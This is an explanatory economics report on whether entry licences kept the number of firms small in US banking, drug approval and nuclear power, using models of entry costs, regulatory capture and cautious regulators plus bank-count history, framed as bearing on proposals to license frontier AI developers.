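# Whether Licensing Kept the Number of Firms Small in Nuclear Power, Banking and Pharmaceuticals

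## What an entry licence is and how firms are counted

Governments have long required permission to open a bank, sell a new drug or build a nuclear reactor, usually citing safety. Depositors can lose their savings when a bank fails, patients cannot judge a drug by looking at it, and a reactor accident harms people who never bought power from the plant. But refusing permission to dangerous firms may also leave an industry with fewer firms. It is hard to tell how many fewer from the laws alone, because capital costs, demand, mergers and many other rules also affect the number.

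The question has recently become relevant to the debate over licensing frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some supporters of licensing would be glad if it left only a few of these companies. They argue that each independent developer adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake. If each has a 1% chance of making one, the chance that at least one developer errs is about 3% with three developers and about 18% with twenty. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that a developer is equally careful however many rivals it has, and neither assumption is obviously true. Others worry that having so few companies would weaken competition, raise prices, leave customers with fewer alternatives and concentrate power. Both arguments assume that a licence would reduce the number of developers.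 Banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power offer decades of evidence on whether licensing has that effect.

### Permission for what?

An entry licence is permission that a firm must get from a public authority before it may begin an activity. The definition of "license" in the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* covers permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". For counting firms, what the permission attaches to matters much more than what it is called.

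A bank charter covers the firm itself, so each refusal means one fewer bank, at least until the organisers reapply. A drug approval covers a product. A drug company can be founded and begin research without one, but it needs an approval for each new drug before it can sell that drug. A reactor licence covers a facility, and the applicant is typically an electric utility that was in business long before it considered nuclear power.

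When a regulator turns down a drug or a reactor, the number of firms does not immediately change. Licensing can affect that number only through cost and delay. A small company that depends on one drug may close while it waits for approval, or investors may decline to fund the next such company. This makes the effect harder to measure than in banking, though not necessarily smaller.

### Needs tests and standards tests

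Licences also differ in the grounds on which the authority may refuse an applicant. Under a standards test, the authority admits every applicant that meets set requirements, however many there are. A needs test lets it refuse a qualified applicant because the market is already served. American statutes often express the needs test as "convenience and necessity" or a close variant.

F. W. Pitts and others applied in August 1967 to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, rejected the application under a needs test in April 1968 and, on reconsideration, again in July 1969. The main reason, as Judge Bryan recounted in *Pitts v. Camp*, was that the Comptroller's office could not "reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". A needs test also gives incumbents, the firms already in the market,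 more to testify about than a test of the applicant's soundness probably would. The Comptroller's office confined a 1972 hearing in Memphis on another national charter to the needs and convenience of the community. The applicant called four witnesses and the protesting financial institutions called five, according to a court opinion on Justia, a legal website.

The standards test in American banking dates back to at least the 1830s. In the early nineteenth century, would-be bankers needed a charter from their state legislature, and critics complained of favouritism. Michigan in 1837 and New York in 1838 replaced this system with "free banking" laws. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, these laws let anyone charter a bank in any location as long as government bonds backed its notes. The difference between standards tests and economic needs tests also matters to trade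 negotiators, because economic needs tests count as a barrier to market access under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

A standards test can still limit the number of firms, because meeting standards costs money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, records in its *History of the Eighties* that in 1980 it was discouraging applications from new banks with less than $750,000 in initial capital. It later raised the minimum to $1 million, and in 1992 to $2 million. If standards are expensive enough to meet, they can keep out as many firms as a needs test, which works like a quota.

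The wording of a test is also a poor guide to how strictly officials apply it. During the 1970s the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) approved an average of 58% of applications for new national banks each year. In 1980 it changed its policy, giving more weight to the organisers and their business plan and less to whether the community could support another bank. The average for the 1980s was 89%. Approvals had already begun to climb in 1978 and 1979, so the new policy partly formalised a shift that officials had already made. These percentages leave out everyone who never applied. If organisers know that the Comptroller turns down applications from towns like theirs, they don't apply, and the approval rate makes the policy look more lenient than it is.

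### The three American regimes

**Banks.** A new bank needs a charter from either a state or the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the two levels of government have at times competed for applicants. The *Banking Act of 1935* added a separate federal review for deposit insurance. Banks that already belonged to the Federal Reserve System or to the temporary insurance fund generally kept their insurance without applying. For a new bank, a federal body had to weigh six factors: its financial history and condition, its capital, its earnings prospects, its management, whether its corporate powers fit the purposes of the law, and "the convenience and needs of the community to be served by the bank". The Comptroller certified that these factors had been considered for national banks, the Federal Reserve Board did so for state banks joining its system, and the FDIC's board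 examined and approved the remaining state banks. The community factor is the only one of the six that does not concern the applicant itself, and it allows for a needs test.

Deposit insurance became an entry licence in practice, though not strictly in law, since the 1935 Act did not forbid states to charter uninsured banks. According to the FDIC, regulators seldom thought a new bank viable without insurance, and a state was extremely unlikely to grant a commercial bank charter unless the FDIC had approved the bank's application. States also kept their own tests. In the 1980s, Texas still asked applicants to establish a "public necessity" for the proposed bank. The later codified list of federal factors, which OpenJurist reproduces, retains convenience and needs and adds the risk that the bank poses to the insurance fund.

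**Drugs.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a firm may sell a new drug. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, trace the rules back to a 1906 law that barred false claims of cures on labels but required no evidence before sale. In 1938, Congress began requiring firms to file an application before marketing a new chemical entity, a drug whose active substance nobody had sold before. The application had to show that the drug was safe when used as labelled, and the FDA had 180 days to reject it. After thalidomide caused hundreds of birth defects in Europe, Congress passed amendments in 1962 that also required proof of efficacy. This usually means randomised trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. The amendments also abolished the 180-day limit, so a firm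 could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not acted in time.

The FDA applies a standards test and does not ordinarily ask whether patients already have enough drugs of the same kind. Rare diseases, those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, are an exception. Under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, once the FDA has approved a drug for a rare disease, it will not approve a similar compound for the same condition for seven years. Congress meant this to reward companies for developing such drugs, but it also closes the market to qualified latecomers during that period.

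The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (*Public Law 703*, 1954) made it unlawful to build, own or acquire a reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Act, the Commission "shall issue" commercial licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants who meet three conditions. Their activity must serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will consume, they must be equipped to observe the Commission's safety standards and agree to do so, and they must agree to hand over technical information. The first condition concerns the use of nuclear material, not whether the market needs another firm, so a power company could meet it in a region full of other power companies. Despite the word "shall", the Commission had considerable discretion to refuse, because the Act barred any licence that would, in the Commission's opinion, be "inimical to the common defense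 and security" or to public health and safety. The Act also barred licences for foreign-controlled companies.

The original Act also required the Commission to find in writing that a type of reactor had practical value before issuing any commercial licence for it. Until then, developers could apply for a research and development licence, under which the Commission was supposed to regulate them as little as it could. Congress dropped the practical-value requirement in 1970, as the notes in the U.S. Code (2018) show. The Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power until 1974, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation.

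### What "the number of firms" can mean

The plainest measure is the firm count, the number of firms active at a given date. It obeys a simple identity:

*next year's count = this year's count + entrants − failures − firms lost to merger*

An entry licence directly affects only one of those terms. As an invented example, suppose an industry starts the year with 1,000 firms.

| | Start | Entrants | Failures | Lost to merger | End |
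|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 1,040 |
| Licence halves entry | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Open entry, merger wave | 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 80 | 970 |

The licence halves entry, but the number of firms still rises. When entry is open and many firms merge, the number falls even though nobody has been kept out. A historian who looked only at the number of firms in the last column would therefore blame a licence for the fall in the case where entry was open. For this reason, researchers often prefer the entry rate, which is the year's new firms divided by the number of firms at the end of the year before. In this example, the entry rate is 6% without the licence and 3% with it.

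A licence "kept" the number of firms small if there are fewer firms than there would have been without it. In the table, the comparison is therefore with 1,040 firms, not last year's 1,000. The number without the licence can't be observed and has to be estimated. Adding up the missing entrants, 30 a year for ten years, would overstate the shortfall at 300 firms, because some of them would have failed. In 1983, three years after the OCC relaxed its policy, one of its senior officials said that more than a third of the national banks it had chartered in California over the previous two years were receiving a high degree of the agency's attention, meaning that examiners were worried about them. The terms of the identity affect one another, so a rule that lets in more firms will probably also produce more failures.

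For drugs and reactors, a researcher must also choose whether to count every firm in the business or only those that have won an approval. Danzon and Keuffel write of thousands of small firms entering the drug industry over two decades. Since development alone takes eight to twelve years, many of these firms may have nothing to sell for a long time, and a count of approval holders would miss them. Nuclear power has two groups of firms to count. Reactor vendors design and sell the nuclear steam supply system, the part of the plant that makes steam from fission, while utilities buy and run the plants. In *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the U.S. Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) count only four major vendors but a much larger group of utilities, about half of which bought just one reactor. They treat a utility as having entered when it gets a construction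 licence, and they plot the running total. This is a reasonable way to show how the technology spread, but a running total cannot fall, so it cannot show whether firms left.

The last measure is concentration, the share of an industry's output that its largest firms hold, usually the top four or eight. An industry of a hundred firms in which four make 90% of the sales is far more concentrated than one with ten equal firms, where the top four make 40%. The territory chosen matters as much as the measure. If twenty towns each have three banks of their own, and those sixty banks merge into three chains with an office in every town, the national count drops by 95%, but a customer in any of the towns still has three banks to choose from. Something similar happened in the United States. Kroszner and Strahan (2014), in *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*, report that as bank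 rules were loosened in the last quarter of the twentieth century, the number of banks fell dramatically but local concentration did not increase.

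## What economic theory predicts about licences and firm numbers

Any estimate of how many firms an industry would have had without licensing depends on a theory of what limits the number. In the simplest theory, a licence is an extra cost of starting up. Other theories concern the politics of licensing or how cautious regulators treat unfamiliar firms. Still others explain why some industries that never required a licence ended up with only a few firms, so a low firm count alone is weak evidence that licensing kept the number small.

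### The cost of getting in

Suppose that customers spend a fixed total, S, on some product, whatever its price. N identical firms can each make a unit at a cost of c. Every firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. If one firm makes q units and the whole industry makes Q, the price is S/Q, and the firm's profit before any cost of entry is

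*profit = Sq/Q − cq*

The firm keeps expanding until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. An extra unit brings in revenue but also lowers the price of all the others, so the firm stops where S(Q − q)/Q² = c. Because the firms are identical, Q = Nq, and some rearranging gives

*q = S(N − 1)/(cN²) and price = cN/(N − 1)*

The margin on each unit is the price minus c, or c/(N − 1). Multiplying this margin by the firm's output gives a profit of S/N². The N is squared because each firm gets only 1/N of the industry's sales, and competition lowers the price until the firm keeps only 1/N of that revenue as profit.

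Now suppose that entering costs F, which a firm cannot get back if it leaves. (Spending and profit here are totals over a firm's life, which makes them comparable with a one-off cost.) Firms enter as long as S/N² covers F, so entry stops at

*N = √(S/F)*

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton and point out that it depends on simplifying assumptions, including Cournot competition and fixed total spending. Few real markets fit them exactly. Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves:

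| Total spending (S) | Cost of entry (F) | Number of firms (N) | Price above production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 2 | 7 | 17% |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 11% |

A licence that doubles the cost of entry removes three firms out of ten rather than five, because each missing firm leaves more business for the others. Growth in the market can hide this effect completely. In the last row, the cost of entry and spending have both quadrupled, and there are again ten firms, when there would have been twenty without the licence.

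Waiting for permission also raises F. A firm that spends 1 on a product and then waits seven years to sell it, while paying 10% interest, has to recover 1.95. According to the formula, that delay would leave room for seven firms instead of ten, even if the application itself were free. Start-ups usually pay more to raise money than established companies do, so the same delay probably costs them more.

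The formula gives the number of firms that an industry eventually reaches, which may take decades. If a new licence raises F from 1 to 2, the number doesn't change at first, because the ten existing firms have already paid their entry costs and will stay as long as they cover their running costs. When a firm later fails or two merge, no newcomer fills the gap, because a tenth firm would earn only 1 after paying 2 to enter. Entry resumes only once the number has dropped to six, when a seventh firm could earn 2.04. Comparing the number of firms just before and just after the law would therefore miss the licence's effect.

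When the licence covers a product instead of a firm, as in pharmaceuticals, F is the cost of bringing one product to market. N is then the number of rival products, and one company may own several of them.

A quota, once filled, stops the number of firms from growing with the market, which an added entry cost does not. Suppose the authority allows ten firms, entry costs 1, and spending grows from 100 to 400. Free entry would bring the number of firms to twenty. Under the quota it stays at ten, and each firm earns 4 against an entry cost of 1. A licence is now worth 3, and an owner who may sell it can charge about that much. A needs test falls somewhere between a quota and an added cost, because officials may let in another bank as a town grows, but they decide how much growth is enough.

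A licence that reduces the number of firms does not necessarily harm society, even leaving safety aside. Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show that when entry has a fixed cost and firms sell the same product, free entry tends to attract too many firms. A newcomer earns part of its income by taking business from rivals, which benefits the newcomer but not society. In the first row of the table, the tenth firm just breaks even. Its arrival saves customers about 1.2 through lower prices and costs the other nine firms about 2.1. The case for free entry is stronger when newcomers offer a different product.

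### Why an industry might want a licence

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek and obtain regulation, such as licensing, rather than having governments impose it on them. He also argued that officials design and run this regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now use the term regulatory capture when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Stigler hypothesised that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

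Stigler argued that a powerful industry would ask for control of entry rather than money because new firms would arrive to share the money. Suppose, in the formula, that a government gives each firm 0.75 towards an entry cost of 1. The cost that firms bear themselves falls to 0.25, so the number of firms rises from ten to twenty. The government has spent 15, and no firm is better off. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which he said cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The quotas went to refiners already in business. He thought these refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

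Stigler's most striking figures come from trucking, where firms needed a federal certificate to carry goods between states. He chose the industry because he saw no respectable argument that it needed large firms. The number of licensed carriers operating fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to about 15,900 in 1959, although they hauled far more freight. By the late 1960s the authorities received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates a year, and Stigler implied that these had little chance of success. The falling count isn't conclusive, since carriers can merge, and a carrier could add trucks under the certificate it already had. The applications are better evidence, at least if many of them came from newcomers.

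Stigler thought that an industry gets only part of what it wants from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive more than their share of the benefits. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day and the largest only 3.8%. Official procedures are also expensive. He cited a finding that federal reviews and their delays raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6%. Outsiders can influence political decisions too. Railways had trouble closing unprofitable lines, and small communities obtained television channels that the broadcasting industry would have placed in more profitable locations.

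The number of firms is harder to predict when regulation favours small firms. A captured regulator may shut out newcomers while keeping alive small incumbents that would have failed or sold out in an open market. The industry could then have more firms than it would without regulation but very few new ones, so the exclusion would show up only in the entry rate.

Stigler tested his theory of capture on occupations that need a licence, such as barbers and dentists. He expected states to have licensed an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities, because such groups can organise more easily. All nine statistically significant estimates were in the direction he expected, but more than half of his estimates were not significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". He also found that businesses employed members of licensed occupations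 less often than members of unlicensed ones. This fits the theory, because employers who would have to pay higher wages have a reason to oppose licensing, while scattered customers rarely do.

Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994), in *Economic Regulation*, add that if regulation exists to enrich firms, it should be most common in industries that would otherwise be competitive, since a monopolist already has high profits and little to gain. Trucking fits this prediction well. But they also doubt that organised interests explain everything. Individuals still gave most of the money in American political campaigns, and many people take part in politics for reasons other than their income. Trucking deregulation is particularly hard to explain with the theory, because it happened even though both the industry and its unions opposed it. Defenders of the theory can reply that the benefits of regulation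 must have shrunk, but they then need evidence of this other than the deregulation itself.

### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Stigler later advised economists to work out the purpose of a regulation from its effects. On this view, if large firms do well under a licence, they probably got the licence they wanted. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically why that inference can fail. In his model, which he built mainly with drug approval in mind, older and larger firms do better even though no firm has captured the regulator.

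A firm submits a drug whose benefits the regulator knows but whose danger it does not. Call the danger μ, the number of people the drug would harm each year. Trials provide evidence about μ, but by chance a safe drug sometimes looks dangerous and a dangerous one looks safe. The regulator starts from the average danger of all drugs and moves its estimate towards the trial results as they accumulate. Its uncertainty about the estimate, measured as a variance, after a review of length t is

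*V(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²)*

Here s is the variance in danger across drugs, and σ² is the noise in the trials. If both equal 1, the uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 after one year, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The regulator therefore learns less from each extra year.

The regulator also has to decide when to stop reviewing a drug. Approval brings it a benefit, A, because patients who want the drug stop pressing for it. If the drug turns out to be harmful, the regulator loses its reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug does not restore it. Suppose the regulator discounts the future at a rate of δ a year, so that harm to μ people a year for ever counts as μ/δ today. If it knew μ exactly, it would approve the drug whenever μ was below δA. With A at 100 and δ at 5%, it would approve a drug that harmed fewer than five people a year.

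But the regulator doesn't know μ exactly, and more evidence might change its estimate. It therefore waits until the estimate falls below a barrier, which starts well under five and rises towards five as the uncertainty shrinks. An estimate of 4.9 would not be low enough early in the review. The regulator waits even if it is not risk-averse, because approval is irreversible and waiting leaves it free to decide later. In the model, it never approves a drug immediately. For some drugs, the estimate never falls below the barrier, so the regulator in effect rejects them without issuing a rejection.

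Carpenter then lets firms differ in how carefully they work. The regulator learns about the firm, as well as the drug, from each submission. In his formula, the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about a firm is 1 when the firm is unknown and about a fifth after four approved drugs. The regulator therefore has less to find out when a familiar firm submits its next drug, so the barrier is higher from the start and approval comes sooner on average. This can hold even if the firm has a worse safety record than its less familiar rivals, provided that the record is not too bad and the review is fairly short.

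Being first to treat a disease brings another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a drug that works stop lobbying for more. If a disease has 1,000 patients and each new drug cures half of the remaining patients, the first drug cures 500 people, the second 250 and the third 125. The pressure to approve each successive drug is therefore weaker, and its review takes longer. A later drug can still be approved quickly if it is much better. If the first drug cured 10% of patients and the second cured 90% of the rest, the first would cure 100 people and the second 810, so the regulator would hurry to approve the second. Carpenter notes that large companies developed the first new drugs for AIDS and several other conditions, which suggests that this advantage often goes to them.

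Carpenter predicts how long firms wait for approval, not how many survive, though he notes that a large company can absorb a delay that would cripple a start-up. His model takes the flow of applications as given, although he acknowledges that firms develop fewer drugs when the regulator becomes stricter. The model also assumes that the regulator never forgets, while real agencies lose knowledge when staff leave. He suspects that this loss would help well-known companies even more, since their reputations do not depend on the agency's memory.

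His argument still matters for the evidence in this field because it predicts much of what capture theory predicts, including quicker decisions for large firms. It also implies that appointing honest regulators and insulating them from industry would not be enough to give newcomers an equal chance.

### Price rules and closed entry

Licences often come with rules about prices, and the two together can have a different effect from either alone. If a government sets a minimum price above the competitive level, profits rise and attract new firms. The new firms cannot undercut the others on price, so they compete on quality, convenience and advertising, and the existing firms have to respond. Costs rise until they use up the extra margin, leaving more firms than before, none of them unusually profitable.

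In the earlier example, a price rule that doubled the profit available to each firm would raise the number of firms from ten to fourteen if entry were open. If a licence held the number at ten, each firm could earn up to 2 on an entry cost of 1. The ten firms would still spend some of that profit on better service, since they can compete with one another. But each added service attracts fewer customers than the last, so a firm will stop adding them before it has spent all the extra profit.

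Limits on the interest that banks may pay on deposits work the same way. A limit below the market rate reduces what every bank pays for deposits. Where anyone can open a bank, new banks enter and compete for deposits by offering nearby branches and free services, until a deposit costs a bank about as much as it did before the limit. Customers end up with more branches and less interest than they would have chosen. Where charters are hard to get, banks keep part of the saving. Joskow and colleagues describe similar competition over service in American airlines and trucking, where regulation kept prices high and research found service quality to be excessive.

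Firms in an industry with regulated prices have a particularly strong reason to want entry closed. If incumbents can easily expand, they also need price controls, because they will otherwise compete the profits away among themselves even when nobody new may enter. Stigler noted that a trucking company, for example, could add trucks under its existing certificate.

Regulation can therefore raise or lower the number of firms. Price rules by themselves tend to raise it. If a government introduces price rules and licences in the same year, a count of firms will show only their net effect.

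### Industries that shrink without licences

Nobody needed a licence to start making cars in the United States. Even so, two decades of intense entry were followed by a long decline in the number of manufacturers, and a few of them dominated the industry by around the Second World War, according to Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, found that such declines, which economists call shakeouts, are common in new industries. They studied four sharp ones in America: cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Penicillin is the weakest example of a shakeout without licensing, since drug companies already needed federal permission to sell new drugs. The economist Zhu Wang compares television makers in the United States and Britain, and describes a general pattern in which prices fall,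 output rises and the number of firms first grows and then shrinks.

Technology seems to be the main cause, though economists disagree about how it works. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, stress single inventions. An innovation draws firms into an industry, and those that fail to adopt a later one have to leave. Their model, fitted to data on American tyre makers, suggested that the shakeout of the 1920s was caused by the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, rather than by the number of cars sold. Klepper (1996), in *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle*, emphasises size more. Suppose that research costing 300 saves 1 on every unit. A firm that makes 1,000 units gains 700, while a firm that makes 100 units would lose 200. The large firm's costs fall and it grows, which makes further research worthwhile,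 and its small rivals fall further behind.

Shakeouts are common in new industries but not universal. Klepper's lecture slides, *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, list lasers as an exception. We therefore cannot assume that a licensed industry would have had a shakeout without the licence.

Sutton's work on sunk costs explains why some industries cannot support many firms, even when their markets are large. The formula at the start of this section treats F as fixed, so a bigger market always supports more firms. In many industries, however, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. Once the market is big enough, each tries to win customers by outspending the others. Ford and Stern simulate such an industry. As its market grows from nothing, the number of firms rises to about three. After that, firms use the additional revenue to improve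 their products, and the number of firms slowly falls. Customers still gain, because quality improves faster than prices rise.

A licence might make little difference in an industry of this kind. If competing at the top already costs billions, an application costing a few million more will hardly deter anyone who could otherwise afford to enter. The same application could matter a lot in an industry of small firms. Because of differences like these, *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews an approach based on bounds on concentration. Economists use it to estimate how fragmented an industry could be, given its costs and market size, without predicting an exact number of firms.

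Beraja and Buera apply their model of shakeouts to 155 American digital and AI industries, using data on companies that raised venture capital. In almost all of them the number of active firms peaked only recently, which they read as a sign that these industries are still young. In the median industry, a large firm was 40 times the size of a small one, compared with 33 times among carmakers at that industry's peak. In their model, bigger differences in scale lead to sharper shakeouts. Many of these industries may therefore lose most of their firms in the coming years, whether or not anyone licenses them.

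### What to look for in the data

A falling number of firms fits nearly all of these explanations. They differ more in what they imply about entry, profits and timing.

| Explanation | Entry | Profits | Most telling evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence is costly | Falls after the rule, recovers if the market grows | About normal once firms have paid to enter | Newcomers are larger and better funded than before |
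| The licence works as a quota | Stays low even as the market grows | High | Officials refuse qualified applicants, and licences sell for high prices |
| Incumbents have captured the regulator | Low, though small incumbents may survive | High | Incumbents asked for the rule and oppose new applicants |
| A neutral regulator is cautious | Slower for unfamiliar firms | Higher for familiar firms | Past applications predict speed better than size does |
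| Prices are regulated, entry is open | Rises | About normal | Firms compete heavily on service |
| The industry is in a shakeout | High at first, then falls as many firms leave | High for the few survivors | Similar unlicensed industries shrink too |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A regulator might be both cautious and captured, and Carpenter shows that the two would reinforce each other. He also suggests ways to tell them apart. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, most of that advantage should disappear between large and small firms with the same number of past applications. A firm's safety record should affect how long it waits. The advantage of being first to treat a disease should depend on how well its patients are organised, whereas under capture it would depend on how well companies are organised.

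The effects of a costly licence and a shakeout are harder to separate when the two happen together. If a government introduces a licence twenty years after a new industry begins, just as the weaker firms start to fail, the number of firms would fall even if the law had no effect. Counting entrants and departures separately helps, because a licence mainly blocks newcomers, while a shakeout also drives out existing firms. A comparison with the same industry in a country or state that did not pass the law helps even more.

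Comparing licensed industries with unlicensed ones is riskier, because the licensed industries might have had few firms anyway. According to Joskow and colleagues, the traditional argument for regulating entry was that large economies of scale and sunk costs leave some industries with room for only one or a few firms. If governments acted on that argument, a simple comparison would make licences look more restrictive than they were.

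## The number of banks in the United States since 1837

An industry can require an entry licence and still have many firms. In 1921, the United States had about 30,000 banks, most of which held a state or federal charter. Today it has about 4,200. Bank failures caused much of the decline before 1934, and mergers caused most of the decline since the 1980s, after governments had lifted restrictions on where a bank could do business.

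The longest series comes from *On the Historical Rise and (Recent) Decline in the Number of Banks*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which generally favours free markets. The series runs from 1837, just after the federal charter of the Second Bank of the United States lapsed, to 2017. The 2025 figure comes from the FDIC, and the FDIC total for the third quarter of 2026 appears in EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026).

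| Date | Number of banks |
|---|---|
| 1837 | 788 |
| 1865 | 1,643 |
| 1900 | 10,382 |
| 1921 | 30,812 |
| 1934 | 14,146 |
| 1934 to 1985 | between 13,114 and 14,496 |
| 2017 | 4,918 |
| End of 2025 | 3,815 (4,336 with savings institutions) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4,205 with savings institutions |

The FDIC's headline total includes savings institutions, which specialise in savings deposits and home loans, while the older series covers only commercial banks. Counting only commercial banks, the number fell from 4,918 to 3,815 in eight years, a drop of 22%. If commercial banks still make up the same share of the FDIC's total, about 3,700 of them remained in the third quarter of 2026.

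Sources also disagree about some earlier years. The Federal Reserve's series, in FRED's *Number of Commercial Banks in the United States*, has 29,788 banks in 1921, about 3% fewer than the Mercatus series, and 15,519 at the end of 1934, 10% more. The Mercatus series probably switches in 1934 to banks with federal deposit insurance, which began that year, while the Federal Reserve also counted uninsured banks. Both series fall by about half from 1921 to 1934, by 54% in the Mercatus series and 48% in the Federal Reserve's. For 1900, *The Political Economy of Banking Regulation, 1864-1933* (White 1982) gives 3,731 national banks and 4,405 state banks, together over 2,000 fewer than the Mercatus total. The missing banks may mostly be private ones, which operated without a charter.

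### How two licensors bid against each other

Congress tried to bring banking under federal control with the National Banking Act of 1864. The new Comptroller of the Currency could charter national banks, and a 10% tax on the banknotes of all other banks led most state banks to switch to national charters. National banks had to hold minimum amounts of capital and reserves, faced limits on real estate loans, and could not open branches.

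Many farm towns were too small to support a bank of the minimum size, and a national bank in the nearest city could not open a branch there. From the late 1880s, the states began to fill this gap by passing general laws, as Michigan and New York had half a century earlier, that let organisers open a bank without a special charter from the legislature. They also offered easier terms than the federal government. When the Comptroller surveyed state laws in 1895, all but two had lower capital minimums than the federal one, and only sixteen had any reserve requirements. Between 1890 and 1900 the number of state banks rose by 74%, from 2,534 to 4,405, while the number of national banks rose by 7%, from 3,484.

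This is some of the better evidence in the series that the terms of a licence affect entry, because both kinds of bank operated in the same economy. But it probably exaggerates the effect on the total number of banks. Organisers could choose between the two charters, so some of the new state banks would have opened as national banks if the states had not offered better terms.

Federal officials considered two ways of catching up. In 1895, President Cleveland and his Treasury secretary recommended letting national banks open branches. Country bankers, most of whom ran a single office, did not want to compete with city banks and organised against the idea. Charles Dawes, who became Comptroller in 1898, took their side and promoted smaller banks instead. Congress adopted this approach in the Gold Standard Act of 1900, which allowed national banks with only $25,000 of capital in towns of fewer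 than 3,000 people. The policy put more bank offices in small towns, as branching would have, but it also increased the number of firms.

The states responded quickly. By 1909, every state with a capital minimum above the new federal level had lowered it, except Massachusetts. By 1914 there were 7,518 national banks and 14,512 state banks. White attributes the growth to the lower requirements and a buoyant economy, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. The cost of entry was falling and customers' spending was rising, and both increase the number of firms in the formula from the previous section.

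After 1913 the competition shifted to reserves, the money that banks must set aside instead of lending. Congress reduced reserve requirements for members of the new Federal Reserve System, and by 1915 fifteen states had responded by reducing theirs. The Federal Reserve Board then obtained another cut, and by 1928 twelve states had followed. White argues that the federal government could not negotiate an end to the competition because too many state legislatures and banking authorities would have had to agree. A banker who disliked the terms of one charter could apply for the other, so neither the states nor the federal government could keep strict standards without losing banks.

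### The collapse between 1921 and 1933

The number of banks started falling well before the Great Depression. By the end of 1929 it had fallen to 24,026, according to FRED, so more than a third of the losses up to 1933 had already occurred. The number then fell faster, dropping by another 10,000 in three and a half years to 13,949 in mid-1933. This low point probably leaves out some banks that had not yet reopened after the government closed every bank that March, because the number rose by about 1,600 over the next eighteen months.

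Licensing did not cause these bank failures, although a charter requirement can stop people from replacing a failed bank. The federal review of new banks for deposit insurance did not exist until the end of the period. The Mercatus Center puts much of the blame on laws that kept banks small and confined to one area. A bank with a single office in a wheat town lent mainly to people who depended on wheat, so a fall in wheat prices could ruin many of its borrowers at once.

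Rivalry between the two licensors lowered capital requirements and let in smaller and weaker banks. This raised the number of banks before 1921 and probably led to more failures afterwards. If both licensors had kept their standards high, the peak would have been lower, but the number of banks left in 1934 might not have been very different.

Several states that had banned branching changed their laws so that healthy banks could take over the offices of failed ones. Some of those offices stayed open as a result, so their customers still had a local bank office even though the number of banks in the country had fallen.

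### Fifty years with about 14,000 banks

From 1934 to 1985 the number of commercial banks stayed between 13,114 and 14,496, while the American population nearly doubled. Between 1935 and 1983 the largest one-year drop was 176 banks and the largest gain was 254, both less than 2% of the total.

Part of the explanation is that few new banks opened. The Mercatus Center describes a slow decline in the number of banks until 1959, while regulators were restricting entry, and a slow rise from 1960. A quota would likewise keep the number of banks level in a growing market, but measuring how much the Banking Act of 1935 reduced entry requires estimating how many banks would have opened without it.

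Few banks disappeared, either, and limits on where, or whether, a bank may open further offices help explain why. If the law permits branches, a city bank that wants customers in a nearby farm town can open an office there, or buy the local bank and run it as a branch. If branches are forbidden, the city bank would have to close the local bank's office after a merger, so the purchase is worth much less. The local bank also faces no competition from new branches. A hundred towns with one bank office each must then have a hundred banks, when five banks with twenty offices each could have served them.

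Small banks had fought hard for this protection. In 1909, 26 states had no law against branching. As branches appeared, single-office bankers persuaded all but seven of these states to ban or restrict them, according to White. They had public support in places where branching was unfamiliar. In 1924, Illinois voters voted two to one against a law to permit it. Branching still grew where states allowed it, and between 1920 and 1930 the share of bank loans and investments held by banks with branches rose from 19% to 45%. But these banks were in a few states, and their owners disagreed about what to ask for. The largest wanted to branch nationwide, while strong regional banks preferred limits at the state line or around their own trading area.

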